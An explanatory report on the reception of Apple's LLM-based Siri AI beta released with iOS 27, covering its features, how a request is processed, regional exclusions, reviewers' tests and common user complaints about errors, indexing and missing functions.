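# Siri AI after the iOS 27 launch: early user reception and reliability problems

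## What Siri AI is and how Apple released it

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple builds into its phones, watches, computers and headsets. For most of its history, people have used it for short commands, such as setting a timer or calling a relative. Siri AI is a rebuilt version that runs on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Apple released it as a beta on 14 September 2026, alongside iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system. It can hold a conversation, look things up on the web, search a person's own messages and emails, and carry out tasks inside apps. Many reviewers praised it in its first weeks, while users reported connection errors, slow replies and everyday commands that failed. Knowing where a spoken request goes makes some of those complaints easier to interpret.

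Apple first showed a "more personal Siri" in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference, and built much of its iPhone 16 marketing around it. In March 2025 the company confirmed that the features would be delayed. According to The Keyword (2026), a team under the Apple executive Mike Rockwell rebuilt the underlying system around language models, and Apple presented the result as Siri AI in June 2026. Apple released it that September, two years and three months after the first demonstration. Viticci (2026), in the MacStories review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, puts the delay at two years.

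### What the assistant can do

Apple has its own vocabulary for the new abilities, and reviewers and users have mostly adopted it.

Personal context lets Siri AI draw on the owner's messages, emails, photos and other data to answer a request. When Apple (2026) introduced the assistant in June, its examples included finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended by message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Siri AI can also use data from other companies' apps, but only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's systemwide search. This requirement limited Siri AI in Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, a test of the July beta, where the reviewer had to use Apple's Mail app instead of Gmail before the assistant would find messages about deliveries.

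Onscreen awareness is Siri AI's ability to answer questions about what is on the screen or act on it. For example, someone looking at a football team's website can ask Siri AI to add all the home games to their calendar. An app action is a task Siri AI can carry out inside an app, such as adding a reminder, drafting an email or sharing a set of photos.

Apple's September announcement, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), includes an example that combines several of these. A user asks what a relative suggested doing on an upcoming visit. Siri AI finds the message about baking a family recipe, pulls up the recipe from an earlier email, and adds the ingredients to the grocery list in Reminders, Apple's to-do app. This takes four operations, including extracting the ingredients from the email, and a mistake in any one of them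 spoils the result. The announcement also gives a rough idea of which app actions were available at launch. Users could text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible, both of which they could already do with Siri. Drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook or searching for homework in the note-taking app Notability would come "soon".

Siri AI also has its own app, which the old assistant never had. The app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so a user can start a conversation on an iPhone and continue it on a Mac. On iPhone, people open Siri AI by voice, with the side button, or by swiping down from the top of the screen. On iPad and Mac, it is built into Spotlight, which has a new look.

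### The path of one request

In its June description, Apple names the parts that would handle a simple request such as "add eggs to my shopping list." The Apple Foundation Models are the company's own language models, some of which run on the device and some on Apple's servers. A "system orchestrator" is software that coordinates the models with everything else. The orchestrator can use the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the user's content, and the App Toolbox, which is apparently the set of operations that apps make available. Apple does not give the exact order in which a request passes through these parts, so the order here is partly inferred, and some of the steps probably overlap or repeat.

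1. The device turns speech into text. A noisy kitchen is enough to turn "eggs" into something else. Apple promises a big gain in dictation accuracy, but only on devices that can run its most advanced on-device model. In June that meant the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models, among phones. An iPhone 16 runs Siri AI without it.

2. The orchestrator takes the text and brings in a model and whatever data the request needs. If it misjudges the kind of request, the user might get a web answer about eggs.

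3. Something has to establish what "my shopping list" refers to. The user may have a list called "Groceries" in Reminders, an old note titled "Shopping", or both. This is presumably work for the Spotlight index, and the index may be incomplete. Engadget reported that Siri AI can need several days to index a phone after the update to iOS 27, and that Apple suggests leaving the phone on its charger for longer to speed things up. So a good many phones were probably still indexing while their owners formed a first impression.

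4. The App Toolbox has to contain a suitable operation. Apple tells developers to supply both content and actions through a programming framework called App Intents. If someone keeps the shopping list in an app whose developer has not done this, Siri AI has nothing to call on.

5. A language model turns the sentence into a precise instruction: this item, this list, this operation. It can choose wrongly. If the model is on a server, the request also needs a working connection, and it takes at least as long as the trip there and back.

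6. Reminders carries out the instruction. The eggs could still land on the wrong list.

7. Siri AI replies. A reply that never arrives, after an action that did succeed, would lead most people to repeat themselves, and then there are eggs on the list twice.

In nearly all of these failures, the user in the kitchen sees only that the eggs are not on the list. A user who reports that Siri AI "can't even add to a list" usually knows that something failed but can't tell which step. An error message about the connection is more informative because it points to step 5.

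### Dependence on servers, and Google's part

To estimate roughly how often the model in step 5 runs on a server, Andrew Cunningham, who reviewed macOS 27 for Ars Technica, switched off the Mac's internet connection. Most Siri requests then failed. He concluded that Siri relies primarily on AFM 3 Cloud, one of Apple's server models, and that the local models "can't do much here". Tsai (2026) quotes the passage in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, a collection of excerpts from early reviews.

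The reviewer's observation about the Mac is informal, with no count of requests and no list of which ones failed. Some requests, such as one for a football score, would fail offline under any design because they need information from the web. The observation also doesn't quite establish that the local models are weak. Apple's software might send nearly every request to the server by default and give up when there is no connection, even when the local model could have handled it. The request fails for the user either way. Apple's support page for the new features also lists Siri AI among those that rely on server-side models, so the evidence for this dependence isn't limited to one reviewer's experiment.

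It does make one of Apple's privacy statements easy to misread. The company writes that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device". That can be true, and the eggs can still depend on a data centre. The shopping list is on the phone and so is the operation that edits it, but the model that turns the spoken sentence into an instruction may well be somewhere else. A weak Wi-Fi signal can then defeat a request that involves nothing outside the phone. (Apple's servers for this purpose go by the name Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that they do not store personal data or expose it to anyone, Apple included, and that outside experts can check this.)

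Apple sets daily limits on server-based features, including Siri AI. The limits vary with the complexity of the request, demand on the system, and other factors, and Apple's support page gives no number. 9to5Mac reported that Lilian Rincon, Apple's vice president of AI product marketing, confirmed at the September launch event that most plans of iCloud+, the paid version of iCloud, would include increased access. In November, the support page still described expanded access, for a fee, as coming in the future.

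Google also contributed to the models. MacRumors describes the current Apple Foundation Models as the product of a collaboration in which Apple used the technologies behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says slightly more specifically that Apple used Gemini models in training. Neither account gives technical details. Both describe Google's contribution as part of the models' development, and Apple describes the models that answer requests as its own. ChatGPT remains available as an optional extension.

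### Dates, devices and languages

Apple announced on 14 September that Siri AI "is here", but specified that it "begins rolling out today in beta in English". Apple had said in June that the first public version would be a beta, and the label was still on its support page in November. Users can leave the beta and return to the older assistant, which Apple now calls Siri Classic.

During the summer, people testing iOS 27 had to join a waitlist to get Siri AI. MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026) described the waitlist on the first day of the developer beta in June, similar to the one Apple had used for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in iOS 18. The public beta in July had one too. Testers joined in the Settings app, kept the old Siri while they waited, and got a notification when their turn came. BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* described its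 writer waiting up to 72 hours during the developer beta, while Gizmodo, citing Reddit posts from the same period, put the wait at almost two weeks. It is unclear whether people who installed the finished iOS 27 in September also had to queue, since "begins rolling out" could equally describe a queue or an ordinary staged release.

Siri AI supported only English for the first six weeks. Apple had scheduled French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October, and on 26 October it announced that Siri AI was available in more languages. The device and Siri must be set to the same supported language. Changing Siri's language may make all of Apple Intelligence unavailable until the new language has downloaded, which users could easily mistake for a fault.

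Siri AI needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence. The models listed here come from Apple's support page as of November, and the last column comes from Apple's statements in June and August.

| Device | Supported models | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, iPhone 16 models or later, iPhone Air, iPhone Duo | No |
| iPad | Models with an M1 chip or later, iPad mini with A17 Pro or A20 Pro | No |
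| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3; needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI | No |
| Mac | Models with an M1 chip or later, MacBook Neo | Yes |
| Apple Vision Pro | All models | Yes |

### The European Union and China

On 8 June, Apple contradicted itself about whether Siri AI would be available on the Apple Watch in the EU. Its main press release promised the feature to Watch owners there, but a separate statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), ruled it out because the Watch needs to be paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI, and no iPhone in the EU would have it. Apple kept the exclusion, and by August its Irish website listed the Watch with the iPhone and iPad as excluded devices. Apple's November support page lists the new photo-editing, image-making and browsing features for EU residents but not Siri AI. This is only weak evidence of the exclusion,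 because the same passage also covers Macs.

Apple's stated reason is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. As Apple understands the regulators' position, launching Siri AI on European iPhones would require it to immediately give any rival assistant the same access to the phone, including the ability to read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission rejected this plan and every other one it proposed. The Commission disputes at least part of that account. In August, Lefebvre (2026) reported in *Siri AI en Europe*, for the French site MacGeneration,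 that the Commission had published a question-and-answer page with a rather different version of events.

An iPhone owner in Dublin or Paris who complains about Siri after updating to iOS 27 is almost certainly talking about the old Siri.

In China the exclusion covers every kind of device and extends to the rest of Apple Intelligence. Apple attributes it to regulatory requirements that it is still working through. Apple Intelligence does not currently work on devices bought in mainland China. On devices bought elsewhere, it is unavailable only if the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there, so a visitor with a foreign phone and a foreign account can still use it.

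## What reviewers found in tests and daily use

The technology journalist David Pogue used the beta of Siri AI all summer and grew increasingly excited about it. When the finished iOS 27 came out, he tested the assistant's accuracy with 125 requests and published them, with the results, in his newsletter that week. He called Siri AI "a life changer". Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it "really works", but called it quite good rather than perfect.

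### What Pogue asked

The requests in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) varied in how easily their answers could be checked. Pogue could check the answer to "What's my driver's license number?" against the card. To answer "What are people waiting on me for?", Siri AI has to go through his messages and emails and work out which ones still need something from him. Only Pogue could judge that answer, and even he would have trouble noticing a forgotten promise that Siri AI had also missed. He chose the requests and judged the results himself, which is normal for a newsletter but makes the findings depend heavily on one person's idea of a good answer.

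Snell mentions "a few failures" without giving a number. He thinks they show where Apple has work to do, especially in connecting Siri AI to more apps, including Health, Apple's app for medical and fitness data. A member of the MacRumors Forums found a similar gap in the June beta. When asked about the member's last workout, Siri AI replied that it had found nothing in the calendar. It also couldn't say how many times the front door had opened that day, or which song the member skipped most. These look like failures at the fourth step of the shopping-list example. The workout may well be on the phone, but Siri AI seems to have no operation for reading it.

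Pogue's follow-up describes individual failures in more detail. It is a log of roughly 24 hours in late September, a hectic period he chose so that readers could "see the potential". He recounts 14 requests made between dinner on Wednesday and dinner on Thursday, 12 of which went well. While he was wrapping up a power cord, Siri AI told him through his watch when his flight to Austin left. It found his hotel membership number while other guests queued behind him at the desk. It used an email about two weeks old to tell him what job his interviewer at a festival had once done at CNN. It also named the barbecue restaurant he had visited on his last trip to Austin, apparently from a photo, which he later found.

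In one of the two failures, Pogue asked for his photo with Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive, and Siri AI couldn't find it, though it immediately found photos of him at Apple Park, the company's headquarters. In the other, he asked for "the closest food of any kind", and Siri AI sent him to a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away. When he got there, he found that it was a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

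Both apparent failures are hard to judge. Pogue concedes that he had never labelled Cook in his photo library, so Siri AI may have had no name to search for. The vending machine was apparently where Siri AI said it was, so that answer may have been correct, strictly speaking. One of the successes is also doubtful. Pogue wanted to know where to collect his wife's festival badge and asked for the email about her registration. Siri AI found an email about her ticket, but he doesn't say whether it gave the pickup location.

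### From 14 requests to a failure rate

Twelve out of 14 is a success rate of 86%. With so few requests, luck plays a large part. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that would fit this result, runs from 60% to 96%. (This uses Wilson's method, which copes better with small samples than the usual textbook formula.)

At an 86% success rate, someone who makes 20 requests a day would see about three of them fail. At the bottom of the interval, eight would fail each day, and at the top, slightly less than one. Most people would put up with the lowest failure rate, but they would abandon the assistant within a week if it failed eight times a day.

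A test of 125 requests gives a much more precise estimate of the rate. Suppose, for illustration, that Snell's "a few failures" meant five. The success rate would be 96%, with an interval from 91% to 98%, and the same person would see at least one failure on more than half of days, assuming that failures occur at random. If it meant ten, the rate would be 92%, with an interval from 86% to 96%, and the person would see one or two failures a day.

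When Apple delayed the personal Siri features in 2025, Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, said they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business. That would be four to seven failures in 20 requests, which Apple considered too many. Pogue's day in Austin was too short to rule out a similar failure rate in the released version. Only five or ten failures in 125 requests would rule it out, at least for Pogue's phone and questions.

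That last condition matters more than the width of the interval, because the interval accounts only for chance. Pogue had spent a summer learning what Siri AI was good at, and when the request about Tim Cook failed, he knew another way to ask. The mix of requests in his log is also unusual. Eleven of the 14 requests were for information from the web, a map or his own data. Only three were for tasks: splitting a restaurant bill, correcting a word and sending a photo to his wife. The log has no requests for a timer, an alarm, a reminder or a song.

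A test that tries each request once can also misjudge Siri, because the same request may fail on one attempt and succeed on another. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, a column Viticci wrote in July after a month on the beta, gives two examples. Sometimes he asked a question by voice and got an error, then typed the same question a few seconds later and got an answer. When he asked for the latest single by the singer Phoebe Bridgers, the typed request brought up a two-year-old EP, while the spoken one found the right song.

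Loup Ventures, an investment firm, used to run a stricter test. It asked each of the main voice assistants hundreds of questions in five fixed categories, and graded every reply on whether the assistant understood the question and whether it answered correctly. According to MacRumors (2018), Siri on Apple's HomePod speaker answered 52.3% of 782 questions correctly in February of that year. With that many questions, chance could shift that score by only about three or four percentage points either way. The figure is too old to use for judging Siri AI, but the method would suit it well. Separate grades would have helped with the vending machine example, where Siri AI clearly understood the question and only its answer is disputed.

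Siri is also used so widely that even a low failure rate would produce many failures. AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026) reported in November that Siri as a whole receives more than 2.5 billion requests a day. If 1% failed, that would be more than 25 million failures a day, so favorable reviews and large numbers of complaints can both be accurate.

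### Verdicts formed on the betas

Pogue did at least test the finished software. Most of the other verdicts published around the release came from people who had been using betas. BGR's *iOS 27 Review* (Adorno, 2026) appeared on 11 September, three days before the release. *iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026), written for the Apple site Six Colors after a summer on the betas, appeared on release day. Viticci's long MacStories review also came out at launch, as did a piece by Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, whom Tsai quotes. For years Mehta had barely used Siri beyond timers and alarms, but he now used it repeatedly for complex requests and for questions about what was on the screen. Since he published on release day, he must have formed that habit on a pre-release version.

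Some of this praise, including BGR's "refreshingly polished" and Moren's "marked improvement", is for iOS 27 as a whole and doesn't show how reliably Siri AI works. Viticci called iOS 27 the most stable version of iOS he had ever tested, and said this had been true since the first developer beta. Yet on those same betas, Siri AI kept answering him with "Uh oh, something went wrong".

Viticci's July column is the most detailed account of the beta, and it includes some impressive successes. In Gaeta, on the Italian coast, he photographed a large ship outside a restaurant, and within seconds Siri AI identified it as the Palinuro, an Italian Navy training vessel. He estimates that asking ChatGPT would have taken 20 to 30 seconds, because he would have had to open the app and upload the picture. For the drive home to Rome, he asked for a route with more motorway and fewer mountains. Siri AI suggested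 joining the motorway at Cassino, which turned out to be good advice.

The failures mostly involved Apple's own apps. Siri AI returned an empty list when Viticci asked for the notes in a particular folder, and told him that a note containing a link had no links. When he asked for tasks due today, it listed each one twice. When he asked for overdue tasks, it cut the list short, apologised after he complained, and then cut it short again. In Messages, it found recent texts reliably but struggled with older ones. Errors seemed more common to Viticci when Siri AI took longer over a request, and he wondered whether the larger model on Apple's servers was responsible. He offers this as an anecdote, and it is hard to check because Siri AI doesn't show what it is doing while the user waits.

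Viticci writes in the MacStories column that Siri AI had no trouble when he mixed Italian and English on the drive to Rome, although Apple supported only English at the time. But the request he prints is in English except for "Autostrada" and some place names, so it doesn't show much about how Siri AI would handle a full sentence in Italian. Apple had also already ruled out Siri AI for iPhones in the EU, and Viticci doesn't explain in the column how he came to have it on an iPhone in Italy.

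Beta testers reported opposite results with personal context. Viticci wrote in July that it had "literally never worked" in his attempts. A writer for Cult of Mac, using the first developer beta in June, repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's presentation with questions about his own data, and nearly all of them went as well as Apple's had. The most likely explanation is the Spotlight index, which could be more complete on one phone than on another. The amount of data may matter too. Viticci asked whether the index could handle dozens of apps and several years of content, and his trouble with older messages is consistent with that concern. Neither of them reports checking the index, though.

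By September, Viticci had become more positive about Siri AI, though he still finds its models "subpar compared to the competition", and it can't replace the tools he works with because it has no agent mode. For simple questions, such as an actor's age or the meaning of a word, he no longer needs ChatGPT. He also values Siri AI for doing things inside Apple's apps that other companies' assistants can't. "By and large, what Apple has built works," he writes in a passage that Tsai quotes. He even lists personal context among its three main advantages. Either it had started working for him over the summer or he is describing the design more than his own results.

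Other beta testers were happier from the start. In July, after more than a month of testing, 9to5Mac's Ryan Christoffel wrote in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* that he had got the three things he wanted: answers on any subject, a way to hold a conversation, and the same abilities on every Apple device. Christoffel describes himself as a "casual" user who mostly treats AI as a replacement for web search. His criteria did not include speed or reliability, so Siri could have met all three and still been slow or prone to errors.

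In *The New Siri AI*, a post on his site bzamayo, the Apple journalist Benjamin Mayo found the beta "reliably intelligent" despite its glitches. He thought it was good enough to replace the other chatbots he used every day, although Apple's dictation still lagged a little. Cunningham of Ars Technica was less enthusiastic. He found the new Siri so similar to Microsoft's Copilot and the AI answers in Google Search that it barely seemed worth remarking on, though he meant this partly as a compliment, since Apple had finally caught up.

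Comparisons with the old Siri produced the clearest results. A writer for Techlicious, a consumer technology site, spent a couple of weeks in July comparing the two on everyday tasks. In one test, the writer asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asked which other alarms were set around that time. Siri AI listed one for 7:33 and another for 7:36, and turned both on when the writer said to turn those on as well. This required using the previous exchange to work out what "those" meant. The writer called Siri AI a clear improvement overall, though a couple of its headline features still disappointed.

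Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* covers a longer period. Nick Heer tried a set of requests on Siri in 2018 and repeated them in June on the first beta of Siri AI. When he asked for a romantic Italian restaurant, the old Siri had always mishandled "near my office", but the new one handled it flawlessly. Heer chose these requests eight years earlier, so he can't have picked them to suit the new software, which is an advantage over most of the other tests here.

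### Longer use of the released version

At the end of September, two weeks after the release, Heer (2026) was still impressed, describing Siri AI in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* as "*really* capable software now". His main complaint is that it is slow to respond. When he asks it to pause audio, it takes several seconds. He thinks this should be instant, and he remembers the old version being at least a little faster.

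Heer's account seems to contradict Viticci, who praised Siri AI for its speed, and Engadget's July preview, which called the new Siri "smarter and faster", but Heer and Viticci were comparing it with different things. Viticci's alternative was to get out a phone, open ChatGPT and upload a picture, and five seconds is very good for identifying a ship. Heer was comparing it with the old Siri on one of its simplest tasks, pausing a podcast, where a five-second wait is quite annoying.

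*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), a podcaster's notes from October, contains a similar contrast. While recording a video about an app called Blip, she typed a question asking whether she had ever donated to it. In a second or two, Siri AI found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to make the donation, which delighted her. But she also relies on Siri during long walks "to do all sorts of things", and she says it has "gotten very hit or miss" there since iOS 27.

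AppleInsider's *Siri AI changed how I use my iPhone while driving* (2026) describes the opposite experience in a car. The writer used to use CarPlay, Apple's system for using an iPhone through a car's display, only for podcasts and navigation. Since Siri AI arrived, he has used his phone for more things while driving, in ways he hadn't expected. So hands-free use alone can't explain the trouble on the walks. The connection, the microphone and the kind of request could all differ between a car and a walk.

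The latest of these accounts, and one of the more critical, is Persaud's (2026) *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, written for BGR on 8 November, eight weeks after the release. She considers Siri AI better than the old Siri but still clearly in a testing phase, with inconsistent bugs in how and when it works. Inconsistency was also Viticci's biggest complaint in July. Two people's impressions can't establish that the same faults lasted from July to November, since Apple may have fixed the ones he found and later introduced the ones she found. But they do suggest that the September release didn't fully turn an unreliable beta into a dependable product.

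### Reviewers' habits and devices

Most of these reviewers agree that Siri AI understands requests better than the old Siri did, and that it is most useful for quick questions and for finding things in a user's own data. They disagree about whether it can replace a chatbot, which seems to depend largely on what they use one for. Mayo has switched to Siri AI for his trivia questions, but Viticci can't switch because he runs AI agents for much of his work.

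Several of the most favourable reviewers had also more or less given up on Siri. Snell writes that he has trained himself so thoroughly not to use it that he forgets it's there unless he is testing it. Heer's biggest hurdle has been remembering that Siri can now do things. Mehta had barely used it for years. Pogue had been opening apps instead, and says he has now largely stopped doing that. For them, almost anything Siri AI gets right is a gain, and when it fails they can do the task by hand as they did before.

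People who had built a routine around the old Siri have more to lose. Examples include the podcaster with her walks and the programmer who wrote *Siri is broken* (davep, 2026), who speaks to his watch every day to set timers and reminders. They compare the new Siri with commands that used to work without any thought. This would explain how the same software could seem a big improvement to one group and a step backward to the other, even if it failed equally often for both. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, is an exception. He had long used Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages in the car, and he still calls the new version "a huge upgrade".

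Devices probably matter too. Technology reviewers tend to carry recent, expensive phones, so they are more likely to have the better dictation that the iPhone 15 Pro lacks. If they had used the betas since June, their phones had also had months to finish indexing.

The summer waitlist also let Apple control how many people used Siri AI at once, and the September release opened it to far more people. Reviewers who had finished writing by launch day could not have known whether Apple's servers were slow or overloaded in the days that followed.

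## Complaints gathered from social media and forums

*Five ways that the new Siri AI is frustrating iPhone and Apple Watch users* (Mayo, 2026), published by 9to5Mac six days after the release, sorts complaints from social media into five categories. The list records what annoyed other people rather than Mayo's own verdict. In a post on bzamayo, he had found the beta "reliably intelligent" and written that it "wipes the floor with old Siri".

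The first category is "Network connectivity issues". *Pourquoi le nouveau Siri AI agace tant d'utilisateurs Apple* (Nacer, 2026) groups the complaints, in French, under different headings: network errors, personal content that Siri AI can't find, prompts to unlock the phone (together with slow replies, especially on Apple Watch), and missing functions. The French article is evidently a rewrite of Mayo's, since it uses 9to5Mac's picture and has the same publication time, to the second, so the two count as one collection of posts.

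Mayo also distinguishes between unhappy users who had run into bugs and those who expected Siri AI to do things that Apple had never promised.

### "Sorry, something went wrong"

Some users saw this message repeatedly when they called up Siri AI. Mayo suspected a network problem, although nothing in the message indicated one. Nacer describes a communication failure between the iPhone and Apple's servers, and says some people got Siri AI working again by changing their Wi-Fi settings or turning off their VPN, a service that routes a device's internet traffic through another company's servers.

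A network problem is plausible because most requests seem to depend on a server. A VPN sends those requests through another server first, which can be slow or block some kinds of traffic. It can also make a phone appear to be in another country, which might matter because Apple doesn't offer the service everywhere.

But neither article cites confirmation from Apple, and the successful repairs are weaker evidence than they look. During the beta, Viticci sometimes got an answer just by typing a question a few seconds after the spoken version had failed. If he had turned off a VPN between the two attempts, he might well have concluded that the VPN had caused the failure.

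If the error struck half of all requests at random, someone who turned off the VPN and tried again would succeed half the time, even if the VPN had nothing to do with it. Switching the VPN on and off several times is a much better test, because three failures with it on and three successes with it off would have only a 1 in 64 chance of happening by coincidence. Neither article mentions anyone doing this. People who fixed the problem by turning off their VPN also had more reason to post about it than people who tried it without success. Turning off the VPN is still a sensible first thing to try, because it takes a few seconds and is easy to undo.

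A similar error appeared well before the release. In *Siri AI broken*, a summer thread on Apple's developer forum, a tester asked "When is the next Friday the 13th?" and got "Uh oh, something went wrong." The tester reproduced the error several times, including with other simple questions, and had already restarted the device and checked the network connection. Another tester reported having the same problem since the first beta and finding no solution.

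The tester who started the thread thought such an easy question should not need a server. That may be right, but if Siri AI sends the question to a server anyway, it can fail for the same reason as a hard one. A working internet connection doesn't rule out a network fault either, because the problem could be between the phone and Apple's servers or on the servers themselves.

An Apple engineer who signs as Albert asked whether the error still occurred in the fourth beta, released on 20 July. He then asked for a bug report, passed it to a team, and said Apple couldn't share updates about individual reports on the forum. The thread gives no cause. The error appeared during the summer beta, when Apple was using a waitlist to limit the number of testers, so heavy use after the September release can't be the only reason for errors of this kind, though it may have made them more frequent. The wording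 was different, with "Uh oh" in the beta and "Sorry" after the release, so Apple may have rewritten the message, or these may be two separate errors.

On 1 October, a Russian-language article on a Ukrainian news site, *Проблемы с Siri AI в iOS 27* ("Problems with Siri AI in iOS 27"), described regular dropouts. When the connection to Apple's servers fails, the user gets the "Something went wrong" message and Siri AI loses the context of the conversation. A follow-up like the Techlicious writer's request about "those" alarms would therefore no longer work, and the user would have to start again from the first question.

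Siri AI sometimes fails without showing an error message. Persaud, who had used it since the beta, wrote in November that she would open it, see the bubble that shows it is active, and ask her question, and then it would go silent. This didn't happen every time, she wrote, but "it's enough to be a trend". A lost connection or a microphone that missed the question could cause this. Without an error message, she couldn't tell whether Siri AI had detected a problem.

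### Lists, alarms and lights that Siri AI can't find

According to Nacer, Siri AI replies that it can't find the shopping list in Reminders when a user asks it to add eggs, and that there are no alarms when another user asks it to turn them all off. Nacer says it also loses track of devices connected through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling lights, locks and other household equipment.

These are ordinary requests. Some complaints involve adding eggs to a grocery list, which Apple included among its sample commands for the old Siri in 2024. The samples also included several commands for the home, such as asking whether the front door was locked.

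Nacer suggests that the index may be at fault, and the dates are consistent with this. Engadget had reported that indexing could take several days after the update, and *Siri AI Hands On* describes a wait of a little over a week with the developer beta on an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Mayo published his list six days after the 14 September release, so even someone who updated immediately could still have had an unfinished index when he was collecting posts. If unfinished indexing was the main cause, many of these complaints would have disappeared by October without Apple fixing anything.

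The indexing explanation fits some cases better than others. Several years of messages take time to index, but a phone usually has only a handful of alarms, all in one Apple app, so it would be odd if indexing them took a week. Siri AI may also get alarms directly from the Clock app, in which case the index is irrelevant. Apple's description of the system leaves this unclear.

A comment under MacDailyNews' *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026) raises another possibility. A reader called Nick asked for his "finances" note, and Siri AI told him he had no notes about finances, although the first pinned note in his app was called "Finances 2026". When he asked for "Finances 2026", it opened. If the note had been missing from the index, using the full title shouldn't have helped, unless Siri AI looks up exact titles some other way. It's more likely that Siri AI failed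 to match an approximate name to the real one, and waiting for the index to finish wouldn't fix that. Using the exact title is a workaround, but Nick points out that having to memorise titles defeats the purpose of an AI assistant.

In Nick's other, stranger example, he told Siri that Joe Smith had texted him his address in May, and asked what it was. Siri offered to send Joe Smith a message containing most of Nick's sentence. This looks like a failure at the second or fifth step of the shopping-list example, where the software classifies the request and turns it into an instruction. People also associate this sort of mistake with the old Siri, and Nick may have been using it, because Apple was still admitting people from a waitlist that week. If he was still waiting without realising it, neither of his examples is about Siri AI.

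Stinson (2026) collected more complaints from Reddit in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, published by BGR in November. One shopper asked Siri to mark off certain groceries on a list, which it did, and then to read out the remaining items. At home, the shopper discovered that Siri had left some out. The shopper repeated the request "over and over" and got the same incomplete answer.

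That consistency makes a bad connection an unlikely cause. Siri had also found the list, since it had just ticked items off it. The fault resembles one Viticci encountered in July, when Siri AI cut his list of overdue tasks short twice in a row. Siri may retrieve only part of a longer list, or retrieve all of it and then shorten the answer, but both explanations are guesses. An incomplete list is in one way worse than an error message, because the shopper had no reason to doubt it until it was too late to buy the missing items.

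Other Reddit users in Stinson's article couldn't get Siri to turn on their lights, or said that it didn't register commands from people with certain accents. These complaints may be related, because if the phone misrecognizes the name of a lamp, Siri AI will search for a lamp that doesn't exist and report that it can't find it. The conversation in the Siri app might show whether the request was transcribed correctly, and typing the request would help show whether the problem is in the speech recognition or the search.

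A message in the Settings app also gives a rough indication of whether indexing has finished. In *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*, another thread on Apple's developer forum, nitram1872 reported that a message about "optimising search and Siri" appeared after a beta update and later disappeared. A request that still fails after the message disappears is more likely to have some other cause. The complaints collected by Mayo and Stinson don't include whether the message had disappeared.

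### Demands to unlock the phone

Siri AI sometimes requires users to unlock the iPhone first, even when their settings allow Siri on the lock screen. Nacer mentions people who are driving or wearing AirPods, two situations in which people use Siri to avoid handling the phone. Some of the Reddit users Stinson cites had the same problem when they wanted to hear their messages.

Neither writer gives a cause, but the most likely one is security. Anybody can pick up a locked phone and talk to it, so Apple has a good reason to keep the owner's messages and emails out of reach. Siri AI uses personal data for many more kinds of request than the old Siri did, so this protection may block it more often. It might even require the phone to be unlocked before determining whether a request needs private data. If so, the lock-screen setting lets Siri listen but doesn't guarantee an answer, which many people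 would reasonably find confusing.

AppleInsider was already complaining about the "will-it-never-be-fixed" reply "You'll have to unlock your iPhone first" in its February 2025 article *Siri in iOS 18.4 is getting worse before it gets better*, so these posts alone can't establish a regression. To establish one, someone would have to try the same command on the same locked phone with Siri AI and then with Siri Classic, which would take about ten minutes. Until Apple changes the behaviour, the only workaround that keeps Siri AI is to unlock the phone, which a driver shouldn't do.

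### Missing functions and unmade promises

According to Nacer, Apple states that Siri AI does not yet support requests about Health app data, which the old Siri could handle. This would explain the failed workout question reported on the MacRumors Forums, and it fits the gap that Snell noticed. Because the feature is missing, restarting the phone or waiting for indexing to finish won't help. For this data, users have to open Health or go back to Siri Classic.

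People had also got used to starting a request with "Use ChatGPT", which made the old Siri pass the question to OpenAI's chatbot. Nacer says this no longer works in the same way. ChatGPT is still available as an extension, but the old phrase may cause trouble even for people who have turned the extension on. According to the article on the Ukrainian site, Apple has also limited the ability of outside models such as ChatGPT to read what is on the screen. Both changes look deliberate, although users who relied on the old features would experience them as faults. The simplest workaround is to open the ChatGPT app.

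Some familiar phrasings have become unreliable as well. Nacer writes that Siri AI finds certain commands ambiguous that the old version understood without difficulty, which is particularly annoying for people who say the same few words every day. The change of technology may be responsible. The old Siri was probably better at recognising a limited set of commands, while a language model interprets each sentence more freely and has more ways to misread it. None of the complaints includes enough examples to test this idea. (Nacer also lists complaints about "Ask Siri" buttons that are too prominent, the lack of a clear transcript, and a downward swipe that now opens Siri and Spotlight instead of notifications. These concern the design and have little to do with whether a request succeeds.)

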